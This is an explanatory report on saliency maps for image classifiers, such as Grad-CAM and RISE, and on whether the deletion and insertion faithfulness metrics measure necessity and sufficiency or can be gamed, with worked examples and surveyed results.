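# Can objective faithfulness metrics for saliency explanations be fooled by adversarial explanations?

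## What is a saliency map, and how do Grad-CAM and RISE make one?

A saliency map, also called an importance map, is a heatmap over an image that scores each pixel or patch by how much it mattered to a computer's classification of that image. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence make these maps because image classifiers are deep neural networks, with millions of learned weights that nobody can read as reasons. Checking whether a map is right is harder than making one, because there is no list of the pixels the network really used. So since the late 2010s researchers have also graded maps automatically, with tests that hide or reveal the marked pixels and record how the network's confidence changes. The question for this report is whether a bad explanation can score well on such tests.

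The classifier f takes an image I, a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and returns the probability f(I) that the image shows a given class, such as "goldfish". A network computes this probability for every class at once, but this section considers one class at a time. A saliency map S for that image and class is a grid of the same size with a number S(λ) for each pixel λ. A photograph of a cat and a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog".

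People use these maps mostly to find out why a network made a mistake, which works only if the map correctly shows what the network relied on. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image network, also detects a cow. Their map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they guess that the training photographs contained few black sheep. In a more consequential case, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained the network VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but worse, at 82%, on a test set with a better balance of men and women. The maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. Men made up 78% of the doctors in the search results, and women made up 93% of the nurses. When the team swapped in female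 doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) belongs to a family of methods that is still among the most widely used in computer vision. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that build or refine such methods. Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks and needs access to their internals. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces an activation map, a coarse grid with high numbers wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in late layers respond to things like object parts. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its activation maps still preserve rough positions, which the layers after it lose.

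1. Run the image through the network. Store the activation maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer and the raw score y for the class (the number before the network turns scores into probabilities).
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every activation map, meaning how fast y would rise if that cell's value rose a little.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map. The average is that map's weight: wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
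4. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add them all up.
5. Set every negative cell of the sum to zero (an operation called ReLU), since negative cells probably belong to other classes.
6. Stretch the result, a 14 by 14 grid in the case of VGG16, to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the cells.

This takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it is very cheap.

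The averaging in step 3 turns a whole grid of gradients into one number, which discards the information about where in the grid the gradient was large. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) shows that Grad-CAM maps are therefore not guaranteed to mark the locations the network used. HiResCAM, an alternative, does have this guarantee for networks that end in a single fully connected layer. In one of the paper's examples, Grad-CAM suggests that a network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM marks other parts of the picture too.

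Averaging also favours large objects. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy case with three activation maps of 80 cells each, in which the relevant pattern fills 15, 4 and 2 cells. With a gradient of 1 on those cells and 0 elsewhere, the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern nearly disappears from the final map. The method discards negative gradients and replaces the average with a weighted sum in which every cell has its own coefficient. In the toy case, these coefficients make all three patterns equally strong. In practice they may have little effect, since *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) finds that the method very nearly matches a Grad-CAM that only drops the negative gradients.

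### RISE

RISE, for randomized input sampling for explanation, needs nothing from inside the network. It hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and reads off the class probability each time. A mask M is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, and I ⊙ M is the image multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel, so that a pixel survives at 1 and goes to zero intensity at 0. For images of 224 by 224 pixels the procedure runs like this:

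1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, with each cell equally likely to be either.
2. Enlarge it to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation. The hard borders between kept and hidden cells turn into gradual ramps.
3. Cut a 224 by 224 window out of the enlarged mask at a random position, which shifts the cell borders around from one mask to the next.
4. Multiply the image by the mask and record f(I ⊙ M).
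5. Repeat with 4,000 masks for VGG16 or 8,000 for ResNet50. Average all the masks, weighting each by the probability it produced, and divide by the average value of a mask.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not switching single pixels on and off. Slight changes to scattered pixels can change a network's confidence wildly, for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows. There are also 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible single-pixel masks, compared with 2⁴⁹ for the small grid. Even 2⁴⁹ is far more than the 8,000 masks sampled, and some RISE maps are noisy because they use too few samples.

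What the procedure estimates is

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ],

the expected class probability of the masked image, given that pixel λ is kept. In words: take all the masked versions of the photograph in which this pixel survived, and average the classifier's confidence over them.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for "goldfish" whenever the fish's head is visible and 0.1 otherwise. A pixel on the head then scores 0.9. A pixel of water far from the head scores 0.5, because half of the masks that keep it also keep the head. An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't score zero, and scores are meaningful only relative to one another. RISE also never tests a pixel alone, so a high score means that the classifier's output for the class tends to stay high when the image keeps this pixel and a random half or so of the rest.

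*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places RISE in a family of 26 methods that simulate removing parts of the input. These methods differ in how they remove a part, which model output they examine, and how they summarize the results as one number per part. RISE sets pixels to zero, examines the prediction, and scores each pixel by the mean prediction over the masked images that keep it. Grad-CAM removes nothing, so it falls outside the family. This is one reason the two methods can disagree about the same image and network.

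### Faithfulness and plausibility

When two saliency maps disagree, one can be better than the other in plausibility or in faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out this standard vocabulary.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a recognition system gave to photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the system returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". If a classifier's "cow" probability comes mostly from the grass, a saliency map that marks the grass is faithful, though most people would take it for a mistake. A map that marks the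 animal's head and legs would look right but misrepresent what the classifier relies on. Anyone choosing between the two maps by eye would choose the second, and would not expect the classifier to fail on the beach. Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models and found that even the best frequently relied on such correlations, and *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) notes that scale alone has not removed the bias towards backgrounds.

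Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was arbitrary. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it.

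The same worry applies to tests that compare a map with a box a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network may classify a photograph as "car" partly because of the road, in which case a map that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score. They therefore proposed the deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels and track the classifier's confidence without human input.

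Saliency maps can't be expected to be perfectly faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues write that a fully faithful explanation would be a description of the entire network, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg also report, but don't endorse, an assumption behind heatmaps that each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

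An early attempt to measure faithfulness shows why it is difficult. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how the class score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for three rival methods, but still low. Either Grad-CAM is not very faithful or occlusion is a poor measure of what the network uses, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

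### Fooling the prediction, the map or the score

An attacker can target the prediction, the saliency map, or the score that a test gives the map. Attacks on the prediction are the best known. They change an image too slightly for a person to notice, but the network returns the wrong label. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat in this way until VGG16 returned "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the animals. An attack on the map changes the map while keeping the prediction nearly the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes this as replacing an image x with x′ so that f(x) ≈ f(x′) while g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′), where f is the network and g is the explanation method.

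The attacker can also leave the image alone and change the network. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained standard networks with a penalty on honest maps. This lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points and in one case produced a map for "Indian elephant" that highlighted a fire truck. They had in mind a developer who hides a model's bias from a regulator instead of fixing it. More recent attacks need less access. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) blend a faint trace of a picture from the runner-up class into the image, in a single step and without seeing the network's weights. At one mild setting, this changed a vision transformer's maps by 72%, against 32% for random noise, and moved its confidence by about 1 point. On the older ResNet-18, the attack changed the maps by 38%, against 35% for noise, which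 is better evidence that the maps are fragile than that the attack is effective. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network and retrain it on the results with the correct labels, protects Grad-CAM better than specialised defences. Attacks that tried to keep the prediction and force a chosen map succeeded 0% of the time. The defences they tested lowered accuracy on normal images by 5 to 22 points, and the experiments used one small network and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

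The rest of this report concerns attacks on the score, in which the adversary leaves the image and the network unchanged and supplies only a map, or a method for making maps, that scores higher on a test than it deserves. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury et al., 2024) introduces one such method, SHAPE. People mostly cannot interpret SHAPE's maps, yet the maps beat Grad-CAM's on deletion and insertion. Adversarial training does not defend against SHAPE, because SHAPE does not alter the network or the image.

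## How do the deletion and insertion tests score a map?

Both tests change an image's pixels in the order of their saliency scores, highest first, and record the classifier's confidence as the image changes. The deletion test removes pixels from the full photograph, while the insertion test restores them to a blurred copy. If the map gives the highest scores to the pixels that matter, confidence should fall quickly in deletion and rise quickly in insertion.

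The idea is older than RISE. An early version inverted pixels in images of handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is black or white, and *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces the name "pixel flipping" to that version. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the test to colour photographs. They overwrote blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, one at a time from the most important down, until they had replaced 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. They scored each map by the average drop in the class score over all the steps. As a baseline, they also overwrote blocks in random order. On one of their three datasets, maps built from gradients did worse than the random order.

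### The two algorithms

Petsiuk and colleagues give each test as a short program. The inputs are the classifier f, the image I, the map S, and the number N of pixels to change at each step. Deletion works like this:

1. Record f(I), the class probability for the untouched image.
2. Take the N highest-scoring pixels that remain and set them to 0.
3. Record the class probability for the altered image.
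4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels remain.
5. Plot the recorded probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed. The area under the curve is the deletion score, and lower is better.

Insertion runs the other way:

1. Make a heavily blurred copy I′ of the image and record f(I′).
2. Take the N highest-scoring pixels that are still blurred and copy their original values from I into I′.
3. Record the class probability for the new I′.
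4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until I′ is the same as I.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels restored. The area under this curve is the insertion score, and higher is better.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A smaller N gives a finer curve but requires more runs of the network. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with N = 224 takes 224 steps.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has only four patches, showing a goldfish's head, its tail, some gravel and some water. Map A ranks them in that order, and Map B ranks them in reverse. The probabilities of "goldfish" below are made up.

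| Patches changed | Map A, deletion | Map A, insertion | Map B, deletion | Map B, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| **Area** | **0.25** | **0.70** | **0.60** | **0.30** |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas underneath. With four steps of width ¼, this means halving the first and last values, adding the middle three, and dividing by four. For map A:

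deletion = ¼ · (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.00/2) = 0.25

insertion = ¼ · (0.10/2 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.90/2) = 0.70

Map A wins on both tests, as it should if this classifier recognises goldfish by the fish.

Inserting the most important pixels first leaves the same pixels visible as deleting the least important ones first. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that these two procedures therefore give the same result if they use the same replacement value and every possible step. In the example, map B's deletion order is the reverse of map A's, and it scores 0.60 on deletion. Map A would also score 0.60 on insertion if its patches were added to a grey canvas. It scores 0.70 because the canvas is blurred, which helps the classifier.

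### Only the ranking counts

The algorithms use the map S only to decide which pixels come next. Suppose map A scores the four patches 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0, which looks like a bright fish on a dark background. A second map scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which looks almost uniform. A third scores them 1.00, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so only the head looks bright. People would read these as three different explanations, but all three get 0.25 and 0.70 because they rank the patches in the same order. Four patches have 24 possible orders, so maps of this image can get at most 24 different pairs of scores, ignoring ties.

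*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about both metrics and uses it to train a network that produces maps with good scores. Two maps that look alike can also score differently, because the test processes pixels one by one, in an order that a viewer can't see in a blob that looks uniformly red. Grad-CAM sets its negative cells to zero, which can leave large areas with equal values, and the published test algorithm doesn't specify the order in which to process those pixels.

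A newer metric, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, does account for the sizes of the numbers. *FRInGe* (2026) describes it as measuring whether the share of the map's total restored or removed at each step changes in line with the classifier's confidence. It could tell the three goldfish maps apart.

### Grey for deletion, blur for insertion

The network needs a value at every position in an image, so a program can't delete a pixel without replacing it. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant grey, and for insertion they add pixels to a blurred canvas.

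For insertion, they worry that a constant canvas introduces misleading evidence. If the restored region happens to be oval, its sharp outline may lead the classifier to predict "balloon". A blurred canvas does not create such edges. They add that blurring raises the insertion scores of all the methods.

They reject blur for deletion, where they write that "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". A good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain, so its confidence hardly drops.

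The RISE paper presents deletion as a causal test, on the grounds that removing the cause of a decision should change the decision. But the probability can also fall because grey blotches confuse the network, and a fast fall then doesn't show that the network relied on the missing pixels. Using grey instead of blur is still reasonable, because a blurred patch keeps some of the information that the test is meant to remove. All the methods are also tested with the same grey, so its side effects would cancel out in a comparison if grey did equal harm wherever a map put it. The RISE paper gives reason to doubt that. RISE uses smooth, coarse masks to avoid the erratic effects of scattered changes, yet the deletion test blanks out individual pixels with hard edges, in whatever pattern follows from the map.

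Researchers still disagree about what to replace pixels with. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Petsiuk and colleagues for its method but blurs pixels in both insertion and deletion, although Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blurring for deletion. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that setting pixels to zero can leave unnatural black patches, and that blurring is gentler but also produces images unlike the originals.

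### The 2018 results

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared RISE with Grad-CAM, LIME and a sliding-window method. LIME hides patches of similar pixels at random and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. The sliding window covers one 64 by 64 pixel square at a time.

| Network and test | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sliding window |
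|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, deletion (lower is better) | 0.1076 | 0.1217 | 0.1232 | 0.1421 |
| VGG16, deletion (lower is better) | 0.0980 | 0.1014 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| ResNet50, insertion (higher is better) | 0.7267 | 0.6940 | 0.6766 | 0.6618 |
| VGG16, insertion (higher is better) | 0.6663 | 0.6167 | 0.6149 | 0.5917 |

RISE has the best score in every row, but some margins are small. On VGG16 its deletion score beats LIME's by 0.0034, and the standard deviation of RISE's score over three runs was 0.0025. Its lead is much clearer on insertion. RISE probably benefits from resembling the tests, because it also darkens parts of the image and measures the class probability. The table doesn't include a random ordering, so a reader can't tell how much of a score like 0.12 any map would get regardless of its quality.

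The paper attributes better scores on ResNet50 to its being the better classifier, but only the insertion scores are better. All four methods have worse deletion scores on ResNet50 than on VGG16, perhaps because a stronger network keeps its original prediction for longer as pixels are removed. Because a score depends on the network as well as the map, it is only useful for comparing maps of the same network.

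### The counterparts for text

Researchers who study language models have a similar pair of tests. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, call the words that an explanation marks a rationale. Write x for the text, r for the rationale and m for the probability of the class that the model predicted from the full text. Then

comprehensiveness score = m(x) − m(x without r)

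sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model rates a film review as positive with probability 0.95. The probability drops to 0.30 without the marked words and to 0.90 with only the marked words. The comprehensiveness score is the first drop, 0.65, and the sufficiency score is the second, 0.05. A high comprehensiveness score is good. A low sufficiency score is also good, because it means the marked words alone lead the model to nearly the same answer.

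The sign of the sufficiency score is easy to get backwards, and papers differ on it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reverses the sign so that higher is better for both scores, then adds the two together in its tables. From here on, this report uses DeYoung and colleagues' sign, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

Some explanations give every word a number instead of marking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results, an approach they adapted from Samek and colleagues. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while random orderings of the words scored 0.058 and 0.330. They don't claim that these are the best possible metrics, and they describe measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

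### The tests in 2026

Deletion and insertion are still the usual way to show that a new saliency method is faithful. Eshghi and colleagues list them first among the metrics in their review of class activation mapping. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for image classification, object detection, image captioning, and finding the object that a phrase refers to.

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer, need a substitute for the class probability. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, keep the model's original response fixed, including its reasoning, and measure how probable that response remains as they remove parts of the input. For a response y of n tokens (words or pieces of words) and an altered input X, they compute

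f(X) = exp( (1/n) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens. They run this on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, two families of open models, and in one version they rank image patches and words of the prompt in a single list.

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar likelihood for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but rescales it so that a blank image scores 0 and the original scores 100. It reports single points on the curve instead of the whole area under it. On captioned photographs, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the likelihood to between 71 and 86, depending on the saliency method. Adding the top 5% to a blank image left it within 0.2 of zero for every method. At that size, the deletion test could separate good maps from bad ones, but the insertion test hardly could.

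Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) measure perplexity in *DEX-AR*. Perplexity rises as a model becomes less sure of the expected answer, so a *larger* area under the deletion curve is better. They divide by the perplexity for the intact image and remove up to 90% of the pixels, so a model unaffected by the removal would score 0.9. On a set of questions about images, the eight saliency methods they tested on LLaVA-1.5 scored between 0.88 and 0.93. The differences between these scores mean little, because the removals barely affected the model's confidence on average.

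Researchers have also applied the tests beyond still images. *READ* (2026) ranks whole video frames, or patches within them, and subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get one number. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies the tests to models that control robots. It removes blocks of the robot's input, reruns the task from the same starting point and records whether the robot still succeeds.

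Software libraries also differ. InterpretDL uses mid-grey for both tests and takes the plain average of the recorded probabilities, which would turn map A's deletion score of 0.25 into 0.29, though the gap shrinks as the number of steps grows. Xplique uses ten steps by default, and according to its documentation, the number of steps and the share of the image removed can change the score drastically. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, adds to these factors the size of the pieces, the replacement value, and whether the test follows the predicted or the correct class. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even for the same network and images.

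## Do these tests measure necessity and sufficiency?

Petsiuk and colleagues call deletion and insertion "causal metrics". *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* is more specific, matching deletion to necessity and insertion to sufficiency. The match is loose, though, and for some networks no saliency map can do well on both tests.

In logic, a condition A is necessary for B if B is false whenever A is false, as air is necessary for human life. A is sufficient for B if B is true whenever A is true, as being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. So if A is necessary for B, then B is sufficient for A. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that this reversal doesn't hold for causes. Oxygen may be a necessary cause of a fire, but the fire is not a sufficient cause of the oxygen.

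### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, gave the causal definitions that researchers still use. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), for example, starts from them. Let X be 1 if the possible cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Write Y₁ for the value Y would take if someone set X to 1, and Y₀ for the value Y would take if someone set X to 0. Then

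PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

PN is the probability of necessity. It looks at cases where the cause and the effect both occurred, and gives the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. PS, the probability of sufficiency, looks at cases where neither occurred, and gives the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the effect. PNS is the probability of both together, meaning that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. One equation links all three:

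PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) · PS

Pearl's firing squad example shows how much PN and PS can differ. Two perfect marksmen both fire if a court orders an execution, which it does with probability ½, and neither fires otherwise. The cause is the first marksman's shot, and the effect is the prisoner's death. If both men fired, the prisoner would have died without the first shot, so PN = 0. If neither fired, a shot from the first marksman would have killed the prisoner, so PS = 1. PNS is then ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½.

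Pearl thinks a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency. If necessity were enough, the oxygen in the room would explain every fire. A test of sufficiency alone would rule out a shot from 1,000 metres as the explanation for a death, even if the shot hit, because shots from that distance nearly always miss.

These quantities are hard to estimate for people, because nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same patient, who either took the drug or didn't. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, therefore derive upper and lower bounds. They also show that if the cause never prevents the effect, PNS is P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1), which an experiment can measure. Neural networks are much easier to study, because a researcher can run the same photograph through the same network with and without a patch and see both outcomes. But the researcher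 still has to decide what counts as removing the patch and how much of the rest of the image to show.

### Necessary and sufficient pixels

Watson and colleagues carry the two notions over to models. They define a factor c as a condition that an input z either meets or fails, such as "the head is visible". They also fix a context, the distribution of inputs over which they take probabilities. For a model f and an output y,

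PS(c, y) = P( f(z) = y | c(z) = 1 )

PN(c, y) = P( c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y )

Sufficiency is thus the share of inputs with a visible head that the model calls "goldfish", and necessity is the share of inputs called "goldfish" that have a visible head. Watson and colleagues compare these to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts the output from the factor. Their PN differs from Pearl's. Pearl asks whether removing the cause would make the effect disappear, which in Watson and colleagues' terms is the question of whether hiding the head is sufficient for the opposite output.

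For a classifier that outputs only yes or no, the RISE score of a pixel is the probability of sufficiency (PS) of the factor "this pixel is kept", with the random masks as the context. SHAPE scores a pixel by the average drop in confidence when masks hide it, which is closer to Pearl's necessity.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines sufficiency and necessity for sets of pixels in the way that comes closest to the deletion and insertion tests. A set is sufficient if the image keeps its original label when every other pixel is masked. A set is necessary if masking only that set changes the label. Both definitions also require that no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

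### What the two curves record

Suppose a classifier answers only yes or no, and let Rₖ be the k highest-scoring pixels in a saliency map. At step k, the deletion curve is 0 if removing Rₖ changes the answer, which makes Rₖ necessary (leaving aside the rule about smaller parts). The insertion curve is 1 if Rₖ alone restores the answer, which makes Rₖ sufficient. So the insertion score is roughly the fraction of k values for which Rₖ is sufficient, and the deletion score is roughly the fraction for which Rₖ is not necessary.

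The scores omit most of the information one might want about necessity and sufficiency. With 224 steps on a 224 by 224 pixel image, a test covers only 225 of the 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible sets of pixels. Each set must also contain the one before it, although the best set of ten features need not contain the best set of five. Watson and colleagues compared sets of top features from SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature by its average contribution, with sets that their own algorithm had chosen as a whole. In data on loans and spam emails, the algorithm's sets had a higher probability of sufficiency at every size from one to nine features. This is expected because the algorithm searches for sets that score highly on this measure, but it shows that the top features in a ranking need not be the best set of that size.

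Averaging over sizes also loses information, because very different maps can get the same deletion score. Suppose the probability stays at 0.8 until a quarter of the pixels have been removed, then falls to zero. The area under the curve is 0.2. With another map of the same image, the probability drops to 0.2 almost at once and stays there until nearly all the pixels have been removed, so the area is again about 0.2. The first map's top quarter is fully necessary, while the second map's top few pixels account for most of the confidence but not all of it.

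The curves also track a probability, while Kelly and Chockler's definitions concern the label. ResNet50 labels one of their photographs "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels is sufficient for that label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, so it would add almost nothing to an insertion score. A larger set, both necessary and sufficient, reaches 0.757. Showing the rest of the photograph lowers the confidence to 0.6.

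In another photograph, a small set of pixels is sufficient for "ladybug", but uncovering at most 20 more pixels changes the label to "newt". The first set is sufficient when the rest of the image is masked, but logical sufficiency would require the label to stay the same whatever else is visible. Tian and Pearl's shortcut is also unsafe here, because showing more of a ladybug can change the label from "ladybug" to something else.

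Everything so far also depends on the value that replaces a removed pixel. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses black-and-white images in which a horizontal bar is a complete row of black pixels. A classifier that detects these bars could be tested on an image with exactly one. If removed pixels turn white, every pixel of the bar is necessary. If they turn black instead, the bar survives any deletion, so no set of pixels is necessary. Every row of a completely masked image would then be a bar, so the empty set would be sufficient.

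The same thing happens with real models. Watson and colleagues studied why a neural film-review classifier wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. They replaced words with "plate" rather than the standard placeholder for an unknown word, because the classifier labelled the placeholder itself as positive.

Kelly and Chockler deal with this by defining a stricter kind of sufficient set, which must restore the label under several replacements. They see no natural equivalent for necessary sets. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the model's output over the values the missing features could plausibly have, given the features that remain. They write that this is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The RISE tests do neither. They use grey for deletion and blur for insertion, so the two tests define absence differently, whereas Pearl's PN and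 PS share one definition.

### Two pairs of patches

Even with a single replacement value and a complete list of steps, necessity and sufficiency can favour different maps. In an example constructed for this report, an image has four patches, A, B, C and D. A model outputs 1 if A and B are both present or C and D are both present, and 0 otherwise. It might recognise a bird from its head and beak, or from its wing and tail.

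| Patches changed | Order A, C, B, D: deletion | Order A, C, B, D: insertion | Order A, B, C, D: deletion | Order A, B, C, D: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Area** | **0.375** | **0.375** | **0.625** | **0.625** |

The order A, C, B, D gets the best deletion score because it breaks both pairs within two steps, the fastest possible. But it needs three steps to complete a pair on the empty canvas. The order A, B, C, D gets the best insertion score because it completes a pair in two steps, but in deletion it leaves C and D intact until the third step. No order is best on both tests, because deletion favors starting with one member of each pair and insertion favors starting with a complete pair. Cases like this are a problem for any claim that one explanation is optimal on every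 metric.

Of the 24 possible orders, the 8 that begin with a complete pair score 0.625 on both tests, and the other 16 score 0.375 on both. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as *READ* does for video, gives 0 for every order, so the combined score can't rank one map of this model above another.

In Pearl's terms, A and B together are sufficient but not necessary while C and D are present, like the first marksman. A and C together are necessary but not sufficient. A set needs at least three patches to be both necessary and sufficient.

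A good saliency map of this model would probably give the four patches equal scores, because they play identical roles. RISE would do this, scoring every patch ⅝ if it hid each one half of the time. The order of the patches, and therefore the result of both tests, would then depend entirely on how the program breaks ties.

Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe a cat that a classifier could recognise from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, measured how redundancy affects insertion and deletion scores. They divided each curve by the network's confidence in the original image, so their insertion scores can exceed 1. For a photograph of a starfish, a map from their tool ReX got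 an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32. The map has four separate peaks, each marking a region that is sufficient for "starfish", so the program has to remove a lot of pixels before all four are gone. For a photograph of a bison with only one sufficient region, the deletion score was 0.1.

Chockler and colleagues conclude that a low deletion score does not indicate a good explanation. This conclusion favors their own method, ReX, which searches for sufficient sets and does better on insertion than on deletion. On ImageNet photographs and ResNet50, ReX scored 1.11 on insertion, the best of nine methods, and 0.34 on deletion. Grad-CAM came second on insertion with 1.01 and last on deletion with 0.41. GradientSHAP had the best deletion score, 0.10, but scored only 0.65 on insertion. Redundancy may explain part of this reversal. GradientSHAP's maps are also diffuse,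 and deleting scattered pixels may just disrupt the network's classification.

Their conclusion is slightly too strong. In the example with two pairs, the lower deletion score correctly picks out the orders that start with a necessary pair, but these aren't the orders that start with a sufficient pair. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise treats necessity and sufficiency as complementary answers that are each incomplete. It also finds that many common explanation methods don't reliably identify features of either kind.

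### Are pixels the right causes?

Deletion and insertion are causal tests in at least one sense, because they change the input instead of observing it. In Pearl's example, someone who sees that a sprinkler is on can infer that the season is probably dry, but turning it on reveals nothing about the season. A deletion test similarly sets the pixels directly and leaves the network unchanged. Covert and colleagues trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the probability of "goldfish" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the fish's head is turned grey, the change to those pixels caused the fall. A hidden common cause can't explain it, as one might in a study of patients.

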